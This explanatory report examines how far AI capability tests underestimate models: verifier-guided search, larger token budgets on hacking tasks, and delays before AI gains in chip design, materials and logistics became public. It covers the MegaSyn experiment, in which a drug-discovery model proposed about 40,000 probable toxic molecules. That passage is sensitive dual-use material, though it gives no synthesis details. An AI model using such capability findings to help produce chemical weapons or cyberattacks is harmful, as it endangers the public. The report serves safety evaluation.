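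*EvolVE* (Hsin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested search guided by a circuit simulator on chip-design problems from version 2 of VerilogEval. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 80.1% of the problems with 300 independent attempts at each, and 87.8% with 300 attempts that built on the simulator's results. DeepSeek-R1 improved from 95.5% to 98.1%. The gains are modest because a problem already counted as solved if any of the 300 independent attempts was right, and because DeepSeek-R1 had little room to improve. Guidance didn't always help at first. After 15 attempts at each problem, a third model, GPT-OSS-120B, had solved 89.7% with guidance and 92.9% without it.

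The quality of the feedback affected the number of attempts more than it affected the final score. When the simulator reported the proportion of tests a design passed, rather than only pass or fail, DeepSeek-R1 needed an average of 2.49 attempts per problem instead of 4.78.

Hsin and colleagues also used the search to improve circuits that already worked. On six harder problems, the product of power, delay and area was 17% lower on average than in designs by people, including entrants in a Taiwanese chip design contest. In a longer search on a circuit for multiplying matrices, the search changed the architecture, and the calculation time fell from 1,280 to 776 nanoseconds.

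The largest measured gains have come from letting models run longer. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the token limit on hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' time horizon about sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours to 14.

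AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the highest limit cost around $10. Each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate, so further gains become steadily more expensive. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern in longer simulated attacks, with no plateau.

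Software projects can run for longer still. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, models have to rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt nearly all of a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, for $251, though it may have seen the original code in training. Epoch AI thinks an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. One of the largest tasks ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. According to Epoch AI, many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 a task.

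Long runs don't help on every task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that extra spending raised scores on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, but did not meaningfully improve them on BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work. AISI suggests that more computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, and less where feedback is absent, slow or noisy. For example, an attacker can run an exploit to see whether it works, while a defender who misreads a log may get no sign of the mistake.

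The effect of specialist tools is hard to separate from a verifier's, because a simulator serves as both. The Naptime scaffold and the test logs on Phoenix-bench both produced gains by giving a model better ways to investigate or check its work. Gorantala and colleagues also gave AlphaEvolve the output of a profiler, which shows where a program wastes time and memory. Within 24 hours on 100 chips, the search made one operation 2.5 times as fast as the experts' version. They did not repeat the search without the profiler, so its share of that gain is unknown.

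Hints from experts can help a system perform better. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on the circle problem three times with a prompt full of expert advice and three times with a minimal one. It reached the best known result in all three runs with the advice and in one of the three without. This is weak evidence, because even if the advice made no difference, four successes in six runs would be split this way one time in five.

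Gideoni and colleagues have stronger evidence for the value of restating the problem. On one mathematical bound, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods in their comparison matched it. They then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482, again at a cost of $20. Rewriting the problem improved the bound by more than ten times as much as AlphaEvolve's original search had. Learning to restate problems well takes time, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that subject experts spent many months learning how to guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

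The value of private training data is the least certain, since companies that have such data rarely publish what it adds. Hsin and colleagues note that models trained specially on Verilog often fail to beat the best general models, and they partly blame the shortage of good public designs. A chip company with decades of its own designs does not have that shortage, so a large gain is plausible but not established. Engineers can also use private data without training on it, by putting it in the prompt. The AlphaEvolve experiment that removed background from the prompt suggests that this matters.

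Multiplying these figures together would not give a reliable estimate of the total elicitation gap, because a model may solve the same problems with a better hint as it would with a longer run.

### Are there sudden abilities?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) reported abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. In multi-digit arithmetic, for example, small models scored near zero, and scores rose sharply in larger ones. If dangerous abilities appear this way, tests of weaker models give little warning.

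Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which traced many of the jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Under such scoring, a model that gets more digits right still scores zero until the whole answer is correct. When they gave credit for partly correct answers, much of the improvement was gradual and predictable.

A gradual gain in a model's reliability can have a sudden effect on its usefulness. If a job has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the job with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. At 99% per step, it completes 82% of jobs. Someone who measures single steps sees a gain of nine percentage points, while a company that needs finished jobs sees an unreliable assistant become a useful one. An attacker who needs all 20 steps to succeed would see the same change.

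A verifier can raise the completion rate on long tasks without a better model. Suppose it catches every failed step and lets the model try that step once more. If the two tries are independent, a 90% success rate per step becomes 99%, because both tries fail only 1% of the time. Connecting the verifier then raises the completion rate for a 20-step task from 12% to 82%. Testers who compare one release of the model with the next would miss this gain because the model itself has not changed.

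A token limit can hide an ability just as completely. AISI built a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested finished the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test limited to 10 million would have recorded only failures.

Later work has not fully settled the dispute. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their training loss (their error in predicting text) fell below a threshold. This happened even with scoring that gave partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain every jump.

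AISI had estimated that time horizons in hacking doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024. Two models from 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than the trend implied. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Both models solved nearly all of the longest tasks in the suite, so their estimated time horizons are very uncertain. The trend also depends on the token budget. For models released over the previous year, it was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer that always tests with the smaller budget would therefore underestimate both how capable its models are and how fast they are improving.

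### Can developers do the same?

Besides testing models without safeguards, a developer can copy what its customers do, since the search methods are public and a $2,600 run is cheap for a company of that size. Newer models may also depend less on elaborate methods. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget among ten runs helped recent models less than older ones on all five benchmarks, though they tested only six models.

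This objection to the worry is strong for hacking, because anyone can check whether an exploit works by running it on the target program. A developer that copies a customer's methods and spends as much should find most of what the customer would find. If the developer finds less because it tested with a small budget, it could have chosen to spend more.

In engineering, an AI developer often lacks the means to verify a model's solutions. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, Google supplies the models, the program database and the software that writes prompts, but the customer must build the evaluator from its own knowledge of the field. A chipmaker's evaluator might use a factory's confidential process data, and a logistics company's might use years of orders and contracts. Google can run the same search for its own chips, but not for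 a customer's unless the customer shares the evaluator and the data it uses.

Developers can partly make up the difference by testing with substitutes. Hsin and colleagues ran their search with free chip design software, which was more than 30 times as fast as the commercial tools, and then used the commercial tools to confirm the results. A developer could do the same and would probably discover that its model had become much better at designing circuits in general. It would be less likely to discover an ability that depends on one factory's data, or on a way of stating the problem that a customer's experts took months to find.

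Testers also have limited time. SecureBio had 18 days between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report, one day less than the 19-day MirrorCode run. A developer can start testing earlier, on unfinished versions of a model, but it cannot test for weeks on every problem that thousands of customers might try, and it doesn't know in advance which ones matter.

Forecasting could save some of this effort. Jones and colleagues used small samples to predict how often rare behaviour would appear across up to a thousand times as many prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used some prompts from a collection to make reliable estimates for others it had not tested. Both methods need test prompts that resemble those in real use. A developer could use them to estimate the results of 10,000 attempts at a familiar task, but would need a sample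 of a chip company's private problems to predict success on those.

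## What has AI use in chip design revealed, and how late did the public learn of it?

Google, OpenAI and Meta have used AI models to improve their own chips and the programs that run on them. The earliest gain with a known date is a better way of distributing work in Google's data centres. Google used it for more than a year before telling the public. Companies that sell chip design software, by contrast, tend to announce AI agents before most customers can buy them.

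In the table, "first use" means first use in real work rather than the first experiment. Where a company has given no date, the estimate relies on other dates from the company or outside analysts.

| Gain | First use | First public account | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling in Google's data centres | Before mid-May 2024 | May 2025 | More than 12 months |
| Faster code for training Google's Gemini models | Probably in the year before the announcement | May 2025 | Probably 12 months at most |
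| AI's help in designing OpenAI's Jalapeño chip | Between mid-2024 and October 2025 | October 2025 | 15 months at most |
| Size of the circuit savings on Jalapeño | By November 2025 | August 2026 | At least 9 months |
| Faster AI-written code for Jalapeño | Probably summer 2026 | August 2026 | Probably under 3 months |
| Meta's KernelEvolve | Unknown | By July 2026 | Unknown |
| Synopsys's design agents | By July 2026 | June 2025 | None (announced first) |

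These are delays for the public, and the detection lag may have been much shorter. Google, OpenAI and Meta develop models as well as use them, so their safety staff could have heard of a gain from a colleague. The announcements don't mention whether or when that happened.

### AlphaEvolve inside Google

Google's scheduling software, Borg, assigns jobs to machines in a data centre. A machine with free processors but no free memory can't take another job, so the free processors stand idle. AlphaEvolve, Google's system for evolving programs, produced a short function that rates how well a job fits a machine. According to Novikov and colleagues, the function recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

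When Google announced AlphaEvolve on May 14, 2025, this function had been in production for over a year. Google must therefore have found it by early 2024, using the models of that time, and then tested it before using it on real jobs. The lag between discovery and announcement was at least twelve months and may have been several months longer.

AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel, a small program that carries out one heavy calculation on an AI chip. It found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about 5% of training time. The saving in labour was larger, because optimising a kernel had taken Google's engineers weeks and the automated search took days.

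The best-known result in hardware is a change to the TPU, Google's own AI chip. AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily. Google checked that the new circuit computed the same results and put it into an upcoming TPU, so the public learned of the change before the chip came out. The result is easy to overrate, because existing tools could already make the same change. In their June 2025 paper, Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the software that turns circuit descriptions into logic gates had independently found the simplification, though AlphaEvolve made it at an earlier stage of the design.

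A year later, Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly to design TPUs. In a May 2026 update from Novikov and colleagues, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describes a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next generation of the chip. The update doesn't quantify the gain. According to the update, AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better cache replacement policies (the rules for what a fast memory discards when it is full), work that had previously taken people months.

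Outsiders waited longer to try AlphaEvolve. Google opened it to selected customers in December 2025, at least 19 months after the scheduler went into use, and Vuskovic and Nawalgaria date AlphaEvolve's general release to July 2026.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño chip

OpenAI designed its first chip, Jalapeño, with the chip company Broadcom to run trained models. OpenAI (2026) unveiled the chip on June 24 and said the companies went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. OpenAI believes this is the fastest development of any advanced, high-performance chip made for a single purpose.

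In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) date tape-out to November 2025, about 16 months after the first hiring. This is compatible with the nine-month figure if OpenAI spent the first seven months recruiting and planning, and began the design in about February 2025. But Shan and colleagues also write that design work began in mid-2024, so the nine months may leave out some early design work.

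OpenAI's models helped engineers explore possible designs, shorten the rounds of measurement and verification, and optimise arithmetic circuits. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI claims that AI reduced the area of the matrix engine, which multiplies matrices, by 10%, and the area of the SIMD units, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, by 8%. About 11% more of the smaller matrix engines would fit in the same space. OpenAI told the analysts that the new circuits were also better in speed and power, but didn't specify the exact conditions. The comparison was with the initial versions of the circuits, which engineers would presumably have improved by hand without AI.

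The public first heard of this work in October 2025, a month before tape-out. In a company podcast on the partnership with Broadcom, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that its models had greatly reduced the area of components that people had already optimised. He added that human experts could have found the same changes but would have taken longer. This suggests that the models sped up the work rather than doing something the engineers could not. The area figures came out ten months later, in August 2026. In November, OpenAI's *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (2026) discussed the circuit improvements again, as well as work with the chipmaker AMD and work on processors that use RISC-V, an open standard.

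After the June announcement, Brockman told CNBC that the extent to which the models had shortened the schedule "was very surprising to us" (Hertz, 2026, *Meet Jalapeño*). If OpenAI's president was surprised, the company's tests had probably not led him to expect the result, even though OpenAI has better access to its models than any outside tester. But this is one remark by an executive promoting a product. OpenAI has not published a forecast to compare with the outcome, so the remark can't establish a jump in capability.

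The programs that run on Jalapeño allow a more direct comparison between AI and experts. *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that AI-written code ran selected parts of GPT-OSS, a model whose weights anyone can download, 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than the existing code by human experts. OpenAI cautions that these figures don't apply to the whole model. If the selected parts took up 40% of the running time and the new code ran them at 1.8 times the old speed, the whole model would need 0.6 + 0.4/1.8, or about 82%, of the original time. It would run only about 1.2 times as fast.

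Shan and colleagues describe the conditions that made this work possible. OpenAI's verifiers are a simulator that predicts the chip's performance to within 5% and programs that check whether code is correct. People took part in the early kernel work, but OpenAI later relied more on a larger, internal version of Codex, its coding agent. When the analysts tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, OpenAI had no kernels for the type of attention calculation that model uses, so Codex wrote them without help from the kernel engineers.

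At some settings, the amount of work the chip could do more than doubled in less than two weeks. Shan and colleagues also mention interest inside OpenAI in using a million attempts coherently, a hundred times the 10,000 made by the company in the earlier example. OpenAI plans to sell the internal version of Codex to other companies, so in August 2026 it was using a more capable system for engineering than it offered its customers. The analysts watched some of the benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the performance figures.

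### How much of the speed came from AI?

Nobody has published a figure for how much of the time saved came from AI. *'This is how AI should be used'* (Roach, 2026) puts the overall saving at half the typical development time. If OpenAI's nine months is half, a typical project takes 18 months and OpenAI saved nine.

OpenAI attributes the speed to close work between its hardware and software teams, Broadcom's expertise, and the use of AI for parts of the design and optimisation, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Shan and colleagues regard the schedule as evidence that AI accelerates chip design, but they also credit heavy spending, pragmatic design decisions and a very strong team. They say starting from scratch may also have helped, because OpenAI didn't have to keep the chip compatible with older software. According to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom built Jalapeño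 inference processor*, it was unclear whether the companies had used AI extensively.

The time AI saved depends heavily on the missing information. If AI halved the time for tasks that make up 40% of an 18-month schedule, it saved 3.6 months, which is 40% of the total saving. If those tasks make up only 10%, it saved less than a month. The tasks also have to be ones that hold up the rest of the project, or finishing them early doesn't shorten the schedule.

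Measuring AI's contribution properly would require comparing similar teams working on similar chips with and without AI. OpenAI's second chip, already far into development, will not provide that comparison, because the engineers now have more experience and the models have improved. For now, the reductions in area and the faster code are reasonable evidence of what AI contributed to parts of the chip, but the nine-month schedule is poor evidence because too many other things could explain it.

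### Meta's KernelEvolve

Meta's paper *KernelEvolve* (2026) gives a more technical description of a system in regular use, an agent that writes kernels for the models that choose which adverts people see. These models run on NVIDIA and AMD chips and on Meta's own chip, MTIA. An engineer specifies what a kernel must do, and KernelEvolve then runs a scored search much like AlphaEvolve's.

Language models' training data does not include the proprietary architecture of Meta's MTIA chip. Meta therefore gives its KernelEvolve agent a store of knowledge about the chip, and the agent adds relevant parts to its prompts. Meta reports that this lets the agent generate good kernels for hardware that was not covered in the underlying model's training. This is some of the best public evidence that private data can extend what a model can do even without further training.

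Meta reports that KernelEvolve cut development time from weeks to hours. In tests, it produced correct code for 160 standard operations on each of three types of hardware, or 480 combinations. Experts typically need two to eight weeks to optimise one kernel for one type of chip. At that rate, one person would need roughly 20 to 80 years for all 480, although many of the operations are probably simpler than average.

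KernelEvolve's largest speed-up was 17 times, measured against PyTorch, a general-purpose software library, rather than against code that experts had tuned for the same job. KernelEvolve also passed all 250 problems in KernelBench, a public benchmark, so the pass rate on that test can't show further improvement.

A missing kernel can matter more than a slow one, because if a chip lacks the code for even one step, Meta may have to run that step on separate machines. In one example, this raised the 99th-percentile response time from 61 to 97 milliseconds. An agent that can write the missing code quickly therefore lets Meta use a new chip for work the chip could not otherwise take on. The July 8, 2026 version of Meta's account describes the system as already deployed, but its summary gives no starting date, so there is no basis for estimating how late the public learned of it.

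### What the software suppliers have measured

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens are the main suppliers of EDA software. Their announcements include large figures, but most are claims about their own products, with too little detail for outsiders to check.

Synopsys showed a first prototype of its agents in June 2025 at DAC, the industry's main design conference, according to a press release republished by CIMdata, a consultancy. In July 2026, Synopsys (2026) said that customers were still evaluating the agents. On September 28, the company introduced Autopilot, a platform in its AgentEngineer range. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) describes seven specialised agents that work alongside a customer's own models and data, with general availability due by the end of 2026. That would be about 18 months after Synopsys showed the prototype.

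AMD was using some of the agents by July. Synopsys reported "initial results" in which they cut the time for a debugging cycle by up to 40%. This is closer to a measurement than a general promise of higher productivity, but it is only the best result. To judge the claim, a reader would need to know the average reduction, the number and type of bugs, and how long AMD's engineers took on comparable bugs without the agents.

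Siemens claims to have made library characterisation more than 10 times faster, according to Futurum's *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*. In library characterisation, engineers simulate the small standard circuits used to build a chip and measure each one's speed and power use under different conditions. The task is repetitive and a program can check the results, so a large gain is plausible. But the figure covers only one step, and a whole design project would speed up much less.

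The 1.5-times gain that Futurum reports for Cadence comes from NVIDIA, which ran Cadence's Jasper verification software and a Synopsys simulator on a new NVIDIA processor. The gain reflects faster hardware and is not evidence of how well Cadence's AI agents design or check a chip.

OpenAI and Synopsys announced a joint model, GPT-Synopsys, on September 30, 2026, as part of what Synopsys calls a multi-year agreement. Yang Liang (2026) reported for the Chinese technology site DoNews that an engineer will be able to set a design goal and leave agents to run Synopsys's tools, interpret the results and change the design, repeating the process until they have a verified result for the engineer to review. Yang's report describes what the companies intend and contains no measured results.

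The agreement could still make capability gains easier to detect. OpenAI will license Synopsys's professional tools to develop the model. With them, it could test its models on chip design much more realistically than researchers can with free simulators, though it would still lack the private data of Synopsys's customers.

### Does production use trail demonstrations?

Sceptics in the industry argue that the announcements are well ahead of daily practice. Zalcberg found in *AI tools* that, as of March 2026, AI was already useful for writing scripts and small blocks under human supervision, and AI-assisted debugging was reaching early production use. But Zalcberg placed agents that design and verify chips with little human help at the "peak of inflated expectations", the stage where enthusiasm is greatest and results at scale are still missing.

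Zalcberg gives four reasons why AI in chip design lags behind AI in software:

- **Training data.** Companies rarely publish their circuit designs. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, has fewer than 7,000 public projects tagged as Verilog or its successor SystemVerilog, out of more than 518 million projects of all kinds.
- **Slow feedback.** A programmer can often test a change in seconds, while a chip simulation may run overnight and a timing check may take half a day.
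- **The cost of mistakes.** A software company can fix a bug after release, while a chip company has to find its errors before tape-out.
- **Proprietary tools.** Little public material exists from which a model could learn how commercial EDA software behaves.

Slow feedback is a particular problem for the kind of search AlphaEvolve performs. If each check takes half a day, 1,000 attempts in sequence would take 500 days. A company can run checks in parallel, but it then needs more computers and software licences, and it can't use the results of unfinished checks to guide later attempts.

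Google, OpenAI and Meta have succeeded in areas where these obstacles are smallest. Each company owns the designs and data it needs, and the tasks mostly involve small pieces, such as a circuit or a kernel, that a program can check fairly quickly. None of the three companies has reported a complete commercial chip that AI designed with little human help. In that respect, the evidence since March is consistent with Zalcberg's view. Synopsys's long evaluation period also supports it, since a customer who is still evaluating a tool doesn't yet depend on it.

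But Zalcberg's assessment predates OpenAI's Astra, and companies are working on at least two of the obstacles. GPT-Synopsys is an attempt to teach a model to use proprietary tools, and KernelEvolve shows one way to make up for missing training data. The assessment is therefore a better guide to why adoption was slow in early 2026 than to what the newest agents can do in December.

The sceptics' argument also applies more to products for sale than to work inside the large AI developers. Suppliers have good reason to announce early to attract customers, while a company that improves its own chips gains little by telling competitors at once. A safety official who followed only product launches would hear about many abilities before they were widely used, but would have missed Google's scheduler for at least a year.

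### Did a system card report any of these gains first?

OpenAI published the Jalapeño code's speed-ups of 1.5 to 1.8 times on August 25, 2026, in an account of engineering work with Codex and Astra. The system card for GPT-6 Astra followed in the autumn.

The evidence on the other gains is less direct. Google's announcement of AlphaEvolve and OpenAI's two announcements of Jalapeño do not mention any earlier report of their results in a system card. An earlier report is unlikely, but only a search of every relevant card since 2024 could rule it out. System cards would not normally cover the supplier agents, because they describe a developer's own model rather than tools that other companies, such as Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, build around AI models and sell.

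Readers also couldn't have worked out from a system card that better scheduling had given Google's data centres 0.7% more capacity, even if the card had described the underlying model accurately.

OpenAI has since started measuring its models' ability to design chips from start to finish, including a RISC-V processor core from a written specification. It published this work on November 18, 2026, the day after it released GPT-6.2 Astra. That model's system card has no group of capability tests for chip design.

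## What has AI use in materials, chemistry and logistics revealed?

The clearest case of a company finding a dangerous capability in its own software comes from drug discovery. The software proposed tens of thousands of probable poisons, and the company found this out only because a conference had asked about misuse. In materials and logistics, the published gains are mostly in speed and efficiency, and there is little evidence of danger.

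### A drug company's molecule generator

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, looks for drugs for rare and infectious diseases. Its specialist model, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules, and a scoring system normally steers it away from toxic ones. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the company was invited in 2020 to speak at a conference on chemical and biological weapons about how such software could be misused. Its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, decided to reverse the program's goal and see what happened.

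MegaSyn proposed about 40,000 substances in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. They included known chemical weapons and many new molecules, some predicted to be more toxic than a well-known nerve agent. Urbina said the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before". The company had not needed a better model or a large computing budget, so the capability must have existed before anyone there thought to look for it. Nobody recorded when it began, so the detection lag is unknown.

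News of the capability spread quickly because the people who found it wanted to share it. They presented it at the Spiez Convergence conference in Switzerland, published a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022, and briefed the White House science office. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering it otherwise, because the company ran the program on its own computer.

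Ekins and Urbina stopped once they had the list, without narrowing it down, making or testing any of the substances, or checking whether the new molecules could be made. The toxicity figures are therefore predictions. A search that keeps the highest scores also tends to collect molecules whose toxicity the scoring program overestimates, so far fewer of the new molecules may be poisonous than predicted.

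Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found ideas that seemed possible in theory did not work in practice. She thought regulation could be premature without evidence that the technology made weapons easier to develop. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied that generating so many candidates so easily could still speed up the process. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the idea of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and said the world already had enough such weapons.

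The sceptics are right that making a weapon takes much more than a list of molecules. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by advisers to the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, lists practical experience, raw materials, equipment and supply chains as other obstacles. But it also warns that AI tools for planning chemical synthesis can now do part of the work that used to require an expert. The MegaSyn experiment is good evidence that a company can have a worrying capability without knowing it, but it does little to show that the capability brought anyone closer to a weapon.

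### Safeguards since then

Ekins and Urbina suggested that developers screen users before giving them access, and offer their models through an online interface that limits what and how much users can request. Few developers have done so. Epoch AI compiled a database of 1,196 AI models in biology released since September 2024, nearly half of them for designing proteins or small molecules such as drugs. Only 3.2% have any documented safeguard, and 2.5% have a documented risk assessment.

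More than half of the models with safeguards are general models. Epoch AI found safeguards on 95% of the leading language models in the database, but on only 1.4% of the other models. About 58% of the models in the database come with public code for running them, and a user with the code and weights can sometimes remove a safeguard. Epoch AI relied on published papers, mostly from universities, and knows little about models that drug companies build for themselves. MegaSyn was such a model, so these figures are of little use for estimating how many companies could repeat its result.

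Recent papers on molecule design treat the risk in different ways:

- *Learning Generative Dynamics for 3D Molecule Generation via Sequential Neuro-Symbolic Constraints* (2026) states that its work involves no models with a high risk of misuse, and therefore describes no safeguards.
- *Probe Before You Edit* (2026) discusses possible misuse but documents no safeguards for releasing the method.
- *Assay2Mol* (2025) accepts that its system could generate toxic molecules but points out that many other models could too. Its developers had not formally studied whether the system adds to the risk from the language models it uses.
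- *HybridMolGen* includes mandatory toxicity filters and promises safety constraints on the released models.

General models could also make the specialist ones easier to use. Many biological tools require users to prepare data, write scripts and interpret technical results. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) argues that an AI agent could help with all of this without advancing biology. Some AI companies have responded by limiting public access to agents that use such tools, according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Those limits don't affect experts who can run the specialist tools directly.

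Other safeguards apply when someone tries to make a substance from a design. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) recommends that a language model in an automated laboratory should be able to propose an action but not authorise it. Separate controls would limit the available chemicals and actions, keep a log and provide an emergency stop.

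OPCW's advisers found that some companies offer synthesis-planning tools with little or no user verification. They recommended that OPCW keep a list of suppliers and develop warning signs of misuse, although OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. In December 2026, OPCW published guidelines to help chemical suppliers check their customers and spot suspicious orders, as reported in Indian Chemical News' *OPCW launches KYC guidelines to prevent diversion of chemicals for illicit use* (2026). These checks can work regardless of which program, if any, designed the molecule.

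### Materials that someone actually made

Claims of discovery in materials science are hard to judge until somebody makes the substance and measures it. One example, from January 2025, is Microsoft's MatterGen, a specialist model that proposes crystals with chosen properties. Researchers asked it for a material with a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 200 gigapascals. They made one of its proposals, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and measured 169 gigapascals, about 15% less. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that the compound had already been reported in 1972 and was in MatterGen's training data.

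A similar dispute had followed the 2023 announcement of A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California. Its developers reported that robots had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. In 2024, a group led by Josh Leeman reanalysed the results and concluded that none of the materials was new, largely because the laboratory had mistaken known compounds for new, more ordered ones. But the robots had mixed, heated and measured samples with little human help, so the dispute is more about whether the materials were new than about the automation. An apparent jump in materials discovery could therefore be a mistake in identifying samples.

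Making a material can take much longer than choosing it. In May 2025, Microsoft announced that its Discovery platform, which combines AI agents with scientific software, had found a candidate coolant for data centres in about 200 hours. Chemists then took just under four months to make it. If the search had been ten times as fast, the project would have finished only about a week earlier.

Self-driving laboratories aim to speed up experimental work. Robots carry out an experiment, instruments measure the result, and software uses it to choose the next experiment. The OPCW reports that these laboratories are still most common in advanced research, but that suppliers increasingly sell standard modules instead of building each system from scratch. It adds that cost, intellectual property and safety concerns make the laboratories' future hard to predict.

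Whether an outsider could notice a gain depends partly on who owns the laboratory. A company with its own self-driving laboratory can keep every result private. A cloud laboratory runs experiments that customers order online, so the provider handles the materials and can record each customer's requests. According to OPCW, researchers at RAND, an American think tank, have identified 15 organisations that run such laboratories. The provider may be the only outsider with a full view of the work, because the customer doesn't need to buy the chemicals or equipment that inspectors usually watch for.

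AlphaEvolve, the search system described earlier, has produced a different kind of gain in materials research by using a general model in a search loop to improve the code of a specialist model. Schrödinger, a chemistry software company, used it on machine-learned force fields, which are models that predict the forces between atoms. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve team reported in May 2026 that both training and running these models had become roughly four times as fast.

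Google's customer summary says Schrödinger's result quadrupled the speed of molecular discovery, but Schrödinger reported a faster calculation and did not report a new substance. A Schrödinger manager also said that faster force fields let companies screen candidates in days rather than months. A fourfold speedup would cut four months of calculation to one, so most of the reduction from months to days must come from something else. None of these materials results shows a dangerous capability.

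### Routes, forecasts and supply plans

At an FM Logistic warehouse in Poland, several dozen workers on electric trucks fill online orders by collecting goods from more than 17,700 locations. Software decides which orders each worker should collect together. Klimowicz and Nawalgaria (2026) report in *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale* that AlphaEvolve improved routing efficiency by 10.4% over the company's previous best algorithm.

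FM Logistic supplied that algorithm as the starting point and wrote a verifier based on 60 tours, a little over an hour of work. The verifier mainly measured distance travelled per item and penalised plans that overloaded a truck, missed an order, assigned a box twice or took too long to calculate. Trans.info's *FM Logistic cuts picking routes by over 10% in AlphaEvolve ‘global first’* describes defining what made a plan better as a key part of the project, because the shortest route might not work in a real warehouse.

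The new algorithm is now in production. Klimowicz and Nawalgaria say it saves more than 15,000 kilometres a year "at full operational scale", which implies that workers previously travelled about 144,000 kilometres a year. Neither account describes a comparison of actual distances before and after the change, so the 10.4% may come from the simulated tours. The gain is still credible because the verifier included many of the warehouse's real constraints.

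Kinaxis, which sells supply chain planning software, has published more detailed results. *How Kinaxis is using AI to build better supply chain software* (Khan, 2026) describes an AlphaEvolve search for a better demand-forecasting program. Kinaxis tested the best program found on data the search had not used. Average error fell from 50.2% to 45.6% of demand, a relative reduction of 9.2%. A measure that gives more weight to large misses fell by 22.6%, and running time fell from 15.87 seconds to 1.50 seconds. The new program used fewer inputs and a simpler model than the one Kinaxis's experts had written.

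A second Kinaxis project dealt with supply plans that involve so many possible decisions that the software must discard some to calculate a plan quickly. The old method discarded every decision that passed a fixed threshold. AlphaEvolve's version ranked the candidates and discarded only a limited number in each round. In early tests, it was about twice as fast as the company's own method and produced plans of similar quality. Khan calls both projects early research rather than production, and the forecasting result comes from a single benchmark.

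Kinaxis (2026) reported a larger gain that did not come from a language model. In a test with nearly 50 million decision variables, it cut planning time from more than three hours to about 17 minutes by using NVIDIA's optimisation software on graphics chips. Someone who saw only the shorter planning time could easily mistake it for a jump in AI capability.

The chemical company BASF used AlphaEvolve to imitate its planners. *How BASF manages thousands of supply chain decisions with AlphaEvolve’s agentic algorithms* (Priese and Nawalgaria, 2026) explains that the agricultural division has 180 production sites and that its planners can't easily see how a local decision affects the rest of the network. AlphaEvolve received three years of records and searched for a program that reproduced the stock levels and production decisions in them. The best program grouped production runs and adjusted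 safety stocks much as the planners did.

BASF reports an improvement of more than 80% over the simple program the search started from. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) describes this as an improvement of over 80% to BASF's "existing planning and forecasting models", which sounds much more impressive. BASF had tested the program on one product's value chain and was not yet using it in operations.

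The table compares these results with others that Google's customers have reported.

| Customer | Reported gain | Compared with | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FM Logistic | 10.4% better warehouse routing | Its previous best algorithm | In production |
| Kinaxis | 9.2% lower forecast error | A program by its own experts | Research |
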